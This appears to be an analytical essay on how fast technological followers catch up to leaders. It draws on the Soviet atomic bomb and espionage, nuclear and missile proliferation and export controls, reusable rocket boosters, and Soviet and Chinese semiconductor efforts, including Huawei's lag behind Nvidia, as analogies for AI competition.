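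Days after Hiroshima, the American government published the Smyth Report, an official account of how it had made the bomb. The report contained little about the plutonium bomb, and the chemistry and machining of plutonium were among the project's real secrets, according to Dennis in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*. But together with material from spies, the report gave Soviet scientists the confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once than the Americans had. This probably saved more money and staff than time, because the Americans had worked on their approaches in parallel.

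Klaus Fuchs was the most important of the spies. He was a German refugee physicist who worked with the British team at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. In June 1945 he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the bomb. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet programme, couldn't tell most of his colleagues about the spying, so he suggested promising lines of research in meetings and left them to do the work.

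Yuli Khariton, who led the bomb's design, and a few trusted colleagues saw Fuchs's documents. They were already working on their own design but decided copying the American one would be safer. Khariton asked for 70 people and eventually needed many times that number. He later said Soviet scientists had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments, and that Fuchs's information had not greatly reduced the experimental work. Khariton had reason to play down the spies' contribution, but his team did have trouble with the engineering even though it had the plans. The scientists had little experience of mass production, and in 1948 the programme brought in a senior mechanical engineer to take charge of that side.

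The Soviet Union also had to build a whole atomic industry, and at first it was short of uranium. In 1945 its teams found more than 100 tonnes of uranium oxide in Germany, and according to Holloway, Kurchatov thought this saved about a year. The Soviet Union also brought German specialists east after the war. A group under Nikolaus Riehl worked out how to make pure uranium metal for the reactors. Others worked on enriching uranium, which did little for the first Soviet bomb because that bomb used plutonium.

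Historians credit espionage with saving the Soviet Union one to two years, according to MiGFlug's *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb*, a popular account. The estimate is plausible, because Khariton's team successfully tested a bomb of its own design in September 1951, two years after testing its copy of the American bomb. The team had learned from building the copy, but that work had also taken time it could have used for its own design.

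If the estimate is right, perfect security at Los Alamos would have lengthened the lag from four years to five or six. The gain would have been smaller if plutonium production was the bottleneck, because a finished design can't speed up a programme that still lacks plutonium.

American officials expected their monopoly to last much longer than it did. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, talked of it lasting up to 20 years, partly because he thought the Soviet Union had too little good uranium ore. According to MiGFlug, only weeks before the Soviet test the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb.

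### Designing a bomb and building one

In the spring of 1964, the Livermore laboratory asked two physicists with new doctorates to design a nuclear weapon using only unclassified sources. It called this the Nth Country Experiment because American analysts wanted to know how easily some unspecified further country could get the bomb. David Dobson worked on it throughout, first with David Pipkorn and later with Robert Selden. The supervisors communicated with the physicists only in writing, so that nobody could give away an answer through a facial expression. The National Security Archive (2025) has published the project's declassified records.

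Livermore had planned for one year, but the work took three, much of it part-time, for a total of about three person-years. A veteran weapons designer then told the physicists that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima explosion. So about twenty years after the first test, a few able newcomers could design a basic weapon using library sources.

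They had some advantages that the wartime scientists lacked. They knew that a bomb was possible, and they could use the laboratory's computers and read two decades of published research on explosives, nuclear physics and reactors. They were also in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates, so the same veteran designer doubted that just any three physicists could have done it.

But the physicists never had to make anything, so the project left out a large part of the task. It estimated that a plutonium plant would cost about $60 million to build and another $10 million a year to run, with a staff of several hundred. The National Security Archive still considers access to fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs, to be the biggest barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons.

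In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that written knowledge isn't enough to build a nuclear weapon, even for someone who has the fissile material. If tacit knowledge matters, a country with complete plans should need about as long as the original inventors, because it has to acquire the same skills again. Its copy should also differ slightly from the original. They find both effects in the Soviet Union and Britain.

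Britain had experienced people as well as information. More than twenty members of its wartime mission had worked at Los Alamos. American law ended the collaboration in 1946, and the British had to leave their written records behind, so they wrote a manual from memory. They knew what the finished bomb should be like, but often not how the Americans had made the parts. In late 1944, British planners expected an atomic research establishment of fewer than 400 people. By early 1952, the programme had over 5,000, not counting industrial workers.

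Britain still took five years, a year longer than the Soviet Union. Other parts of the British state had different priorities and were slow to release skilled staff, and the country had less to spend on fissile material. Priority and resources seem to have mattered more than experience on the original project.

Both countries spent much of their four and five years building reactors and chemical plants, so those times are not clean evidence of tacit knowledge. Livermore's early tests isolate the effect of tacit knowledge better, because when the laboratory opened in 1952, its staff could read everything Los Alamos had written and didn't have to build an industry first. Their first two bombs failed in 1953, and they had no success until March 1955. But they had deliberately tried new designs instead of copying proven ones.

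MacKenzie also concedes that, as far as he could tell in the 1990s, every country's first test had worked, which is hard to explain if designers need years of practice. The first exception was North Korea's test in 2006, which fizzled. The designers who stress the importance of experience mostly worked on advanced weapons with little margin for error, whereas the physics of a basic bomb is more forgiving. Some of them also had an interest in stressing experience, because they were fighting a ban on nuclear testing.

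Dennis takes a more moderate view, which fits this evidence better. A lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a programme, but will make it slower and more expensive, with more early failures. His most striking example is Pakistan. According to news reports, China gave it blueprints and enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982, but this seems to have done little to speed up its programme.

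### Why later followers were slower

In 1960, American officials worried that a new machine, the gas centrifuge, would let 20 to 30 foreign countries produce uranium for bombs, according to documents published by the Wilson Center. In 1963, President Kennedy warned of a world with 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. American forecasters had underestimated the first follower, but these later estimates were far too high. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

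Hymans (2012), in *Botching the Bomb*, counts 17 countries whose leaders committed to building a nuclear weapon. All seven that started before 1970 succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Of the ten that started later, only three had succeeded when he wrote, taking about 17 years on average. Six had failed, and the outcome of Iran's programme was undecided.

The difference in success rates is unlikely to be luck. If the starting date made no difference, a split this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time, leaving out Iran. The 17-year average is less reliable because it covers only three countries: South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa took eight years in MacKenzie's chronology, so the other two must have averaged about 20. The same chronology suggests the slowdown began before 1970, since China took nine years and India, which started around 1964, took ten.

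Hymans blames bad management for the difficulties of later nuclear programmes. Scientists in a nuclear programme need to make technical decisions without political interference, and he thinks most of the later programmes belonged to states whose rulers wouldn't allow this. In 1987 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law asked the head of Iraq's centrifuge team how long the first machine would take. The team's head thought it would take two years but was afraid to say more than one, and was told to do it in 45 days. The rushed machine cracked on its first test run. By 1991 Iraq had spent about $1 billion over a decade without producing any weapons-grade uranium. Libya bought everything the Pakistani smuggler A. Q. Khan had to sell, and inspectors later found much of it still in its packing crates.

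A lack of money doesn't explain the failures. In a later article, *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, Hymans calculates that the countries that failed had a considerably higher average income per person than those that succeeded. China was very poor when it built its bomb, under a general, Nie Rongzhen, who protected his scientists from politics. Hymans treats China as an exception that supports his theory. But good management is easier to recognise after a programme has succeeded, so his explanation may look stronger in hindsight than it would have as a forecast.

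The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 and brought inspections and export controls. Hymans thinks it only partly explains why nuclear programmes slowed down, because the controls were weak until the 1990s and programmes had slowed down at least 20 years earlier. Iraq hid most of a large programme from inspectors throughout the 1980s.

However, his argument does not account for the possibility that the treaty helped persuade rich, well-run countries not to pursue nuclear weapons. If it did, the countries still trying after 1970 were on average less capable, and programmes would have become slower and less successful even if export controls had delayed no one.

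Military force also had mixed results. Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Hymans argues that this turned Saddam's vague intentions into a serious weapons programme and motivated his scientists. The attack sped up Iraq's effort, at least for a while.

In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) disputes that technology controls can keep working. He studied the history of the gas centrifuge, which separates the form of uranium a bomb needs. In his view, nearly any country can now build the basic 1960s version without foreign help or materials that export controls could cover. A small centrifuge plant is also very hard to detect. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that, by his count, 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal staff and technical resources. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that technology was a real barrier at first, but that this barrier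 slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s as ordinary manufacturing improved.

*Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* disagrees, arguing that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea couldn't make centrifuges on their own and relied on illicit or questionable purchases abroad. If so, export controls could have slowed the countries that most wanted a bomb, even if many others no longer needed imports. But the four may have bought parts because that was quicker than learning to make them, in which case the controls delayed them less. Neither account estimates the delay in years. Kemp does accept that Libya, and possibly Iraq, lacked the institutions to run a research programme, and that technology controls can make such weaknesses worse.

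Kemp and Hymans both describe a barrier that no longer falls just because knowledge spreads. The lag formula helps explain why fissile material held poorer countries back for so long. An AI developer can wait for better algorithms to reduce the compute it needs, but the industry needed to make fissile material didn't shrink nearly as fast. If the requirement stays fixed, E is 1, and a follower can only catch up by expanding its capacity. A country that starts with a sixteenth of the industrial capacity it needs and grows by 10% a year takes 29 years. With the growth rates used earlier for AI, a developer with a sixteenth of the leader's compute takes about 15 months.

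A country with the industry to build nuclear weapons may still not want them. Italy and Sweden both developed centrifuges but never built nuclear weapons. Kemp thinks most such countries value their economic and security ties with the United States and others more than a weapon they may not need, and that international condemnation of nuclear weapons also discourages them. He would therefore put more effort into reducing states' reasons for wanting nuclear weapons.

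The decades that passed before later countries got the bomb are a poor guide to how long an AI lead will last, because AI developers can sell a model that matches the leader's and so have much less reason to hold back. The Soviet Union's four years are a better guide, since it put everything it could into catching up, but even its programme had to wait for an industry to be built.

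## Catch-up in rockets and missiles

While the Soviet Union was building its atomic bomb, it was also catching up in rockets with Germany, which had just lost the war. Germany's V-2 was the first long-range ballistic missile. It coasted to its target after its engine had burned for about a minute, and could carry about a tonne of explosive 300 km. It first flew successfully on 3 October 1942, after three failures that year. The Soviet copy, the R-1, flew six years later, on 10 October 1948. In August 1957, the Soviet Union became the first country to fly an intercontinental missile, the R-7.

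### From the V-2 to the R-7

At the end of the Second World War, the most powerful Soviet rocket engine in service produced 1.5 tons of thrust, while the German V-2's produced 27 tons. In *Challenge to Apollo*, Siddiqi (2000) calls the gap staggering because rocket groups in the two countries had done comparable work in the 1930s. One Soviet officer blamed Stalin's purges. Sergei Korolev, who later led the Soviet missile programme, had spent years in labour camps and prison design offices.

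In August 1944, Soviet engineers collected V-2 wreckage from a German test range in Poland. Within a few months, a small team had worked out the missile's layout and recommended copying it. The head of the aviation industry consulted the country's leading aircraft designers, who saw no military use for such rockets in the near future. He broke up the team in November, two months after the first V-2s hit London. Proof that the missile worked did little to win over aviation officials, whereas Hiroshima later brought the Soviet bomb project money and staff. The army's artillery branch did want missiles, and it took over the work in 1945.

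The Americans got the better share of Germany's missile program. Wernher von Braun, the V-2's chief engineer, surrendered to them with most of the leading staff and documents covering 13 years of research. American troops also removed parts for at least 100 missiles from the underground factory at Nordhausen before the Soviet army arrived. The Soviets got the factory, more than 50 tested combustion chambers and about 200 technicians. They later recruited Helmut Gröttrup, a former assistant to the head of the German guidance laboratory, and restarted production in Germany.

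Stalin decided in May 1946 to move the work and the German experts to Russia, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Rest of the Rocket Scientists*. That October, the Red Army put close to 7,000 people on trains, including specialists in many other fields and their families. RussianSpaceWeb's *German A-4 team in Moscow* ("A-4" was the V-2's technical name) counts 177 rocket specialists among them. In the autumn of 1947, a joint team launched eleven V-2s from the steppe north of the Caspian Sea, and about half succeeded. nuremberg.media's *US Launches German V 2 Ballistic Missile* (2021) dates these launches to October and November 1946, but that can't be right, because the specialists were only then leaving Germany.

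The R-1 flew 29 months after Stalin's decision. Korolev's engineers could take apart complete missiles and question the people who had made them, so they lacked very little information. But Soviet factories had to learn to produce the alloys, seals and instruments in the design. A follower that steals an AI model's parameters can skip that step.

German help mattered most between 1945 and 1947, while the Soviets were learning to build and launch the V-2. After that, Gröttrup's group worked in isolation on an island in a Russian lake. According to Zak's *R-1 rocket*, the group designed a rival to the R-1 with thinner tank walls and generally better performance, but the Soviets rejected the design. Some later Soviet missiles had similar features, so historians disagree about how much the group contributed. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* says the Soviets relied on German guidance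 specialists for longer. Most of the Germans went home in the early 1950s.

Von Braun's team stayed in the United States and launched captured V-2s from 1946. But the team's own ballistic missile, the Redstone, first flew on 20 August 1953, almost five years after the R-1, and that launch failed. The Redstone was a new design, which explains some of the delay. A bigger reason is that the American government relied on bombers and gave long-range missiles a low priority until 1954. Until then, having Germany's best rocket engineers saved the United States little time.

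The Soviet Union was in a hurry because American bombers in Europe could reach its cities, and it had no bases near the United States. A copy of the V-2 had far too little range to reach America, so Korolev's engineers first stretched the design, doubling its range with the R-2 and again with the R-5. To go much further they needed far more thrust, but fuel burned unstably in very large combustion chambers. For the R-7 they used engines with four smaller chambers fed by one pump, and strapped four boosters to a central core. All five engines started on the ground, so none had to be lit in flight.

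The Soviet R-7 missile first flew successfully on 21 August 1957 and launched the first satellite, Sputnik, that October. The American Atlas flew its full range in November 1958, 15 months after the R-7. The Soviets had designed the R-7 to carry an early, very heavy thermonuclear warhead, which made it an excellent space launcher. It was a poor weapon because it took hours to prepare, and the Soviets deployed only a few. By the early 1960s, the United States had many more intercontinental missiles than the Soviet Union.

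### Restricting missiles

The Soviet Union sold Scuds, short-range missiles that descended partly from its V-2 work, throughout the Middle East. Other countries were starting to build or buy long-range rockets. *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, lists several worrying cases. Taiwan tested a missile in 1978 that allegedly used American technology and Israeli designs, Iraq tried to buy rocket stages from Italy in 1979, and India launched its own space rocket in 1980.

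In 1987, the G-7 group of rich democracies founded the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). It is a set of shared export rules, not a treaty, and had 35 members by 2021, according to *Missile Proliferation* (Lewis, 2021). The strictest rules cover rockets and drones that can carry 500 kg at least 300 km, as well as major parts such as complete rocket stages. The V-2 would have met this threshold. Space rockets are covered too, because a rocket that can launch a satellite can also deliver a warhead. Members are supposed to refuse nearly all exports in this category. A second list covers equipment and materials that also have civilian uses, and governments judge those exports case by case.

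Supporters of the regime usually point to the Condor II, a missile with a planned range of about 1,000 km that Argentina, Egypt and Iraq were developing together. The project depended on European companies for parts and expertise, so it struggled once European governments tightened their controls. Argentina's new government was short of money and wanted better relations with the United States. It gave up the missile in the early 1990s, sent components abroad for destruction and joined the regime in 1993.

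But Iraq had already extended the range of its Soviet Scuds to about 600 km by lengthening them with parts from other Scuds and giving them lighter warheads. It fired these modified missiles at Tehran in 1988. Stopping the Condor II therefore kept Iraq from getting a better missile, but Iraq still had a long-range one.

The Arms Control Association, an American group, has published very different assessments of the regime. *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime* credits it with helping to slow or stop several important programmes, including the Condor II. Another article calls its success in limiting weapons of mass destruction "minimal at best and dubious at worst". A third, *Stemming the Spread of Missiles*, argues that technical difficulty was not why Argentina, Brazil, Libya, South Africa, South Korea, Taiwan and Ukraine abandoned their long-range missiles. Several of them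 kept developing space rockets. It argues that the principle that countries shouldn't have such missiles mattered more, and that technical barriers keep getting weaker. If so, diplomacy probably bought more lead time than the export controls did.

North Korea and Iran continued their missile programs. North Korea acquired Scuds from Egypt, copied them in the 1980s, then built a larger missile and sold it to Iran and Pakistan. Iran's Khoramshahr is probably based on a later North Korean missile, which was derived from Soviet technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*. Once a follower outside the regime could make missiles, it could supply the next follower. Even so, the article describes the spread of these weapons as remarkably limited. North Korea first flew an intercontinental missile in July 2017,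 sixty years after the Soviet R-7, though its poverty and late start probably explain more of that lag than export controls do.

No one has produced a good estimate of how many years the regime added. Dinshaw Mistry, who wrote a book-length study of efforts to contain missiles, wanted to go beyond export controls. *Two Treaties to Contain Missile Proliferation* (Graham and Mistry, 2006) contrasts missiles with nuclear and biological weapons, which have major treaties against them. Unlike export controls, a treaty could also bind countries that make their own missiles.

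### Ten years to land a second company's booster

A booster, or first stage, lifts a rocket through the lower atmosphere and then usually falls into the sea and is lost. The Chinese company LandSpace says the first stage makes up about 70% of the cost of building its Zhuque-3, while fuel is 1 to 3% of the cost of a launch. In December 2015 the American company SpaceX landed a booster upright after launching satellites into orbit, which no one had done before. Blue Origin, another American company, had landed its New Shepard a month earlier, but that rocket is much slower and doesn't reach orbit.

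SpaceX showed the landing live on the internet. It took almost ten years for anyone else to do the same:

| Rocket | First successful recovery | Lag behind SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Origin's New Glenn | 13 November 2025 | 9 years 11 months |
| China's Long March 10B | 10 July 2026 | 10 years 7 months |
| LandSpace's Zhuque-3 | 19 August 2026 | 10 years 8 months |

The Long March 10B came down into a net on a platform at sea (Zhang, 2026, *Nation nails reusable rocket landing in stunning sea catch*), while the other two used landing legs.

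American restrictions on exporting rocket technology to China probably explain little of China's delay. They didn't apply to Blue Origin, which could hire American rocket engineers and had funding from one of the world's richest men, yet it succeeded less than eight months before the first Chinese success. Blue Origin's record shows that a follower can take a decade even without such restrictions, though we can't tell from one company when Chinese engineers would have succeeded with American help.

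Nearly all of that decade went into building a suitable rocket. New Glenn didn't fly until January 2025, and Blue Origin recovered its booster on the second attempt, ten months later. LandSpace also succeeded on its second attempt, eight and a half months after its first, and the Long March 10B succeeded on its first flight. SpaceX had needed two years of practice descents into the ocean and had crashed two boosters on a floating platform. Knowing that a landing was possible may have helped the others finish sooner once they had the hardware.

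Engines are a large part of that hardware. Zhuque-3 weighs about 570 tonnes at launch, so each of its nine engines has to produce at least 63 tonnes of thrust. According to Xinhua's *China launches Zhuque-3, achieving its first rocket recovery on land* (2026), they can throttle down to 40% of their rated power. One engine alone could therefore produce as little as about 25 tonnes, which is low enough to land a nearly empty stage. If the rocket had a single large engine with the same throttle range, its minimum thrust would be about 228 tonnes, and the stage would climb again instead of landing. Companies whose rockets used a few large engines therefore couldn't make them land just by adding legs.

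The engines also have to restart while the stage is falling at high speed. On Zhuque-3's first flight, in December 2025, an engine relit 3.3 km above the ground but then burned abnormally, and the stage crashed near the edge of the landing pad. LandSpace used the flight data to prepare for its second attempt, according to Global Times' *Zhuque-3 chief commander reveals cause of Y1 rocket's failed recovery* (2026). It couldn't have learned how its own engine would behave by watching videos of SpaceX's landings.

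SpaceX got its practice cheaply because it tried to land boosters on flights that customers had already paid for. It had made 532 successful landings by the day of Blue Origin's first (Wicho, 2025, *Blue Origin consigue recuperar la primera etapa de su cohete New Glenn*). A recovered booster has to fly again before it saves any money, and SpaceX had reflown one within 16 months of its first landing. In November 2026, LandSpace announced that all nine engines recovered from its Zhuque-3 rocket had passed ground tests, but no Chinese company had yet reflown an orbital booster. A LandSpace planner said the hardest decision was which parts to open for inspection, because the company could only learn that from real flights (Chu, 2026, *All 9 recovered engines from China's Zhuque-3 reusable rocket pass acceptance tests*).

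For years, many companies also had little reason to spend money on reusable boosters. If a booster can fly ten times, a company with five launches a year needs only one new booster every two years. The company saves on materials, but its factory stands nearly idle and it must spread the development cost over few flights. SpaceX created its own demand by launching thousands of Starlink internet satellites, and made 165 Falcon 9 flights in 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Starship Catch Brings First Upper-Stage Recovery*. Chinese companies now have large groups of satellites to launch too.

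A follower with little equipment can lose a lot of time to one accident. Tech Times' *Blue Origin Targets New Glenn Return in 2026* (2026) reports that a New Glenn exploded during an engine test on 28 May 2026 and damaged Blue Origin's only working launch pad. By November, the company was aiming to fly again in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Blue Origin Targets January 2027 for Next New Glenn Flight, Reuters Reports* (2026). Also in November, SpaceX lost the booster of its much larger Starship, but the next day it caught the upper stage returning from orbit for the first time. SpaceX's rivals had matched its 2015 booster landing, but it was already working on reusing the whole rocket.

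### When followers copy, overtake or stall

Followers tend to copy when they have the leader's product in front of them and lack the experience to design something better. The R-1 was outdated when it flew, but building it taught Soviet factories to make missiles, and Korolev's team could then design its own. North Korea did the same with the Scud. Restrictions probably work best before or during the copying, while the follower still needs foreign parts. The Condor II was at that stage, but North Korea had passed it by the time the Missile Technology Control Regime was a few years old.

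A follower also has to want something the leader isn't building in order to overtake it. The Soviet Union wanted an intercontinental missile several years before the United States made one a priority, and Germany was no longer competing. Chinese AI developers have a much harder task, because the American companies they follow are trying to build the same thing and spending more on it.

Companies stalled behind SpaceX because they needed new engines, frequent launches and enough customers, and they couldn't get these just by watching SpaceX. AI followers similarly need chips, which they can't get by watching the leader. But they can test ideas many times on small models before a big training run, a failed run doesn't destroy the data centre, and they have customers for a model that only matches last year's best. A ten-year stall is therefore much less likely in AI, unless a restriction takes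 away most of a follower's compute and keeps it from making more.

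## Catch-up in semiconductors

SpaceX's rivals worked towards a fixed goal for ten years. A follower in semiconductors has a harder job because the leading companies release a better generation of chips every two or three years. If copying a chip takes six years and the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, the leader's newest chips will have eight times as many transistors as the copy when it is finished.

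A chip factory makes transistors, which are tiny switches, by building patterns on a disc of silicon called a wafer. A lithography machine projects each pattern onto the wafer with light. After hundreds of steps, the factory cuts the wafer into rectangles called dies, some of which don't work. The share that work is the yield, and engineers raise it mainly by making a lot of chips and finding out which steps ruin them. Each new generation of chips needs new machines and materials, and yields start low again. Companies name the generations in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer ones, although the numbers no longer measure any part of the chip.

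The cost of an advanced chip production line rose from about $1 million in the mid-1960s to $2 billion in 2001 and $15 billion today, according to Flamm's (2024) review of Chris Miller's book *Chip War*. About three dozen companies made the most advanced chips in 2001, and only three do now. Flamm adds that a company's costs fall as its total past output grows, so companies that start early keep an advantage.

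### The Soviet Union copied and stayed behind

Miller's book describes a Soviet bureaucrat who gave engineers a smuggled chip from Texas and told them to "copy it. One-for-one, without any deviations." AI Under Heaven retells the story as a warning to Chinese AI developers. In Miller's view, copying kept the Soviet Union in second place because American companies had moved on by the time each copy was ready. In Freethink's *Why the USSR and China fell behind the US*, he says that American companies also had a vast civilian market, while Soviet factories worked mostly for the military.

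The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) measured the Soviet lag by comparing the dates when equivalent civilian products first reached customers. Soviet versions of six American microprocessors came four to seven years after the originals. The Soviet Union was three to five years behind in memory chips and about a decade behind in magnetic disks. The CIA thought counting quality and volume would add at least several years. Companies outside the communist countries shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected Soviet output was a hundred to a thousand times smaller. Because they had so few chips to learn from, Soviet engineers were slower to find out what caused defects.

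Other estimates range more widely. *The Farewell Dossier* (Totten, 2008), a blog repost of an account of the 1970s, puts the Soviet lag in computers and microelectronics at more than a decade. A 1983 American intelligence estimate, excerpted in the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*, puts Soviet military technology about five years behind overall but up to 15 years behind in some areas of computing. The CIA's *The USSR Confronts the Information Revolution* (1987) reports that experts at a conference thought the country was five to ten years behind in information technology and would probably still be that far behind in 1995. These estimates cover different products, so they don't show a reliable trend.

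American officials disagreed at the time about whether the Soviet Union was catching up. In its 1985 report, the CIA expected the Soviet Union to fall further behind. Six months later, a government paper claimed that Soviet theft and smuggling had narrowed the Western lead, particularly in microelectronics. The paper, which Gates (1985) sent to outside experts with *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*, counted more than 2,500 pieces of Western chipmaking equipment that the Soviet Union had acquired in about a decade. But the government wrote the paper to persuade companies and allies to guard their technology, so it had a reason to stress the theft's success.

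Even a complete factory didn't always help. In December 1976, a Japanese company handed over a new plant in Yerevan for making plated-wire memory, which stores data in magnetically coated wires. The company stopped making this kind of memory itself the same year. The Yerevan plant could make 120 million bits a year but made fewer than 8 million in its first 18 months, less than 5% of capacity. In its report, the CIA blamed poor Soviet metals, not the Japanese machines.

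Flamm isn't satisfied with Miller's explanation. Many Western companies also tried to copy whoever went first, and they usually did badly too, because the first company's costs were already falling. The Soviet Union also struggled mainly with mass production. In the mid-1980s, American investigators found keystroke recorders inside electric typewriters at their Moscow embassy, and the circuits impressed the engineers who examined them. The Soviet Union could apparently make or obtain small numbers of excellent chips for its most important military and intelligence work. Estimates based on civilian products therefore overstate its lag for threats that require only a few good chips.

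### Japan, South Korea and Taiwan caught up

*Contributions of the Electronic Semiconductor Technology* counts 19 pivotal innovations in semiconductors and traces all but one to the United States. Japanese companies bought licences to use them, starting with Sony's licence for the transistor in the 1950s. They then made huge numbers of chips for radios, calculators and other consumer goods. From 1976 to 1980, the Japanese government and five large companies shared the cost of research on the next generation of chips.

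By the time of the CIA's 1985 report, Japan and the United States were both producing 256-kilobit memory chips, while the Soviet Union was several years from doing so. Japanese companies overtook American ones in memory chips that decade, and in 1985 Intel gave up the memory business it had become known for. The US government responded with trade restrictions and subsidies for the research consortium SEMATECH. According to Flamm, the consortium later helped shorten the time between generations of chipmaking equipment from three years to two. American companies regained their lead in total chip sales in the 1990s, mostly by selling chips other than memory.

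South Korea caught up faster. Samsung started making advanced memory chips in 1983, with a design licensed from the American company Micron and with Korean engineers it had hired from American companies. About ten years later, it was the world's largest maker of them.

Taiwan also began with a licence, and in 1976 it sent engineers to the United States to learn from the company RCA. Morris Chang, who had spent most of his career at Texas Instruments, then founded Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) in 1987 with government support. TSMC makes only chips that other companies design, so it gains experience from making all its customers' products. TSMC took about 30 years to pass Intel in manufacturing. But experienced people and government money didn't guarantee success. Flamm points out that Taiwan's effort to build a memory chip industry in the 1990s failed.

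Liang Mong-song's career shows how much know-how an engineer can carry from one company to another. He helped develop several generations of TSMC's manufacturing technology before joining its rival Samsung in 2011. In early 2015, Samsung began selling 14-nanometre chips, some months before TSMC had an equivalent. In 2017 Liang became joint chief executive of SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, which was then making 28-nanometre chips. SMIC reached 14 nanometres in 2019 and 7 in 2021. It had rarely moved so fast before he came, though its other good engineers and a lot of state support also contributed.

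All three countries could buy the best machines and sell to the world's largest customers, while the Soviet Union could do neither. It also had a planned economy that rewarded managers for meeting quotas rather than for improving products, so we can't tell how far it would have caught up if it had had free access to Western equipment.

### China under restriction

The United States has restricted China's chip industry in several steps. From 2018 it pressed the Netherlands to stop the Dutch company ASML from selling extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to China. Only ASML makes these machines, which print the finest chip patterns. The United States restricted sales to Huawei in 2019 and cut the company off from TSMC in 2020. In October 2022 it banned exports of advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. In December 2024 it extended the ban to high-bandwidth memory,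 which AI chips use to move large amounts of data quickly.

SMIC's 7-nanometre chips came to market three years after TSMC's, according to Tom's Hardware's *US sanctions freeze Huawei's Ascend AI chips on older 7nm process node*. TSMC had made its first 7-nanometre chips without extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, so SMIC could follow with the older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines it already owned. DUV machines can print finer patterns by exposing the same layer several times, but this takes longer and allows more mistakes.

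SMIC has moved slowly since then. According to Epoch AI's figures, its best process in mass production in 2026 fits 113 million transistors per square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia is now adopting. That puts SMIC between TSMC's processes of 2018 and 2020. Its backward-looking gap in manufacturing has therefore grown from three years in 2021 to between six and eight years now.

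Low yields make this worse. If defects fall on a wafer at random, with D defects per square centimetre on average, the share of good dies with an area of A square centimetres is

yield = e^(−D × A)

Huawei's best AI chip of 2025 had two dies of about 6.65 square centimetres each, and TSMC made many of these dies. For its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, Huawei relies much more on SMIC, and it shrank the dies to about 4 square centimetres. If there were 0.2 defects per square centimetre, an illustrative figure, the smaller size would raise the yield from 26% to 45%, but each die would also do less computation.

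SMIC also gets results more slowly. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, SMIC takes about eight months to turn a wafer into finished Ascend processors, while TSMC takes about three for a similar process. An engineer who had to wait for finished chips before trying the next improvement could make three attempts in two years at SMIC and eight at TSMC.

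### How far Huawei trails Nvidia

Epoch AI made the most recent independent comparison. It counts total output in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 from 2022, going by computing power on paper:

| | Huawei, 2026 | Nvidia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip compared | Ascend 950 | B300 |
| Peak speed (thousand trillion low-precision operations a second) | 2 | 13.5 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | 4 | 8 |
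| Assumed price | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| AI chips made, all types | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Total output in H100-equivalents | 0.88 million | 23 million |

Epoch AI concludes that Huawei's chips are three to four years behind and will stay that far behind until at least 2030. For raw speed, this estimate currently seems slightly generous to Huawei, because its Ascend 950 is only about half as fast as Nvidia's H100. If Huawei's next chip is twice as fast as the Ascend 950, as planned, it will match the H100 in late 2027, five years after the H100 came out. Huawei expects to come close to Nvidia's B200 in late 2028, four years after the B200 came out.

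Nvidia's best chip is pulling further ahead of Huawei's in speed, even though Huawei's lag in years isn't growing. The ratio between their speeds will rise from about 7 to 17.5 in 2027, much as the Council on Foreign Relations had projected, because Nvidia is improving so fast that each year of lag now means a larger gap. However, the two chips offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar. This helps Huawei because bandwidth often matters more than speed when a company runs a finished model for its customers.

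Huawei also compensates by connecting many more chips into one system. The software for its chips is much less mature than Nvidia's. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

Memory limits Huawei's output of Ascend chips more than SMIC's manufacturing capacity does. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC can process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres or better in 2026, and that making millions of Ascend dies a month would use at most 20,000 of those wafers. But the more powerful chips also need high-bandwidth memory, a stack of memory dies that is difficult to assemble. CXMT, the main Chinese manufacturer, is only starting to make it in volume and is two generations behind.

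Huawei has mostly relied on old stock and foreign parts. Heim writes in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* that news of the 2024 memory controls leaked about five months early, and Chinese companies bought enough memory to last for years. TSMC had also made about 3 million dies for Huawei through a front company. Together, the dies have about as much computing power as a million H100s. Epoch AI expects the memory stockpile to run out in 2026. It estimates that only 240,000 of the 1.5 million Ascend chips made that year use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, while half of all the Ascend chips use a slower kind.

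With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei would make about 1/200 as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and about 1/100 as much in 2028. The gap only halves because, while Nvidia's advantage in usable memory falls from 73-fold to 11-fold, the computing power it gets from each gigabyte rises from 2.7 to 9 times Huawei's. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

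### China's own lithography machines

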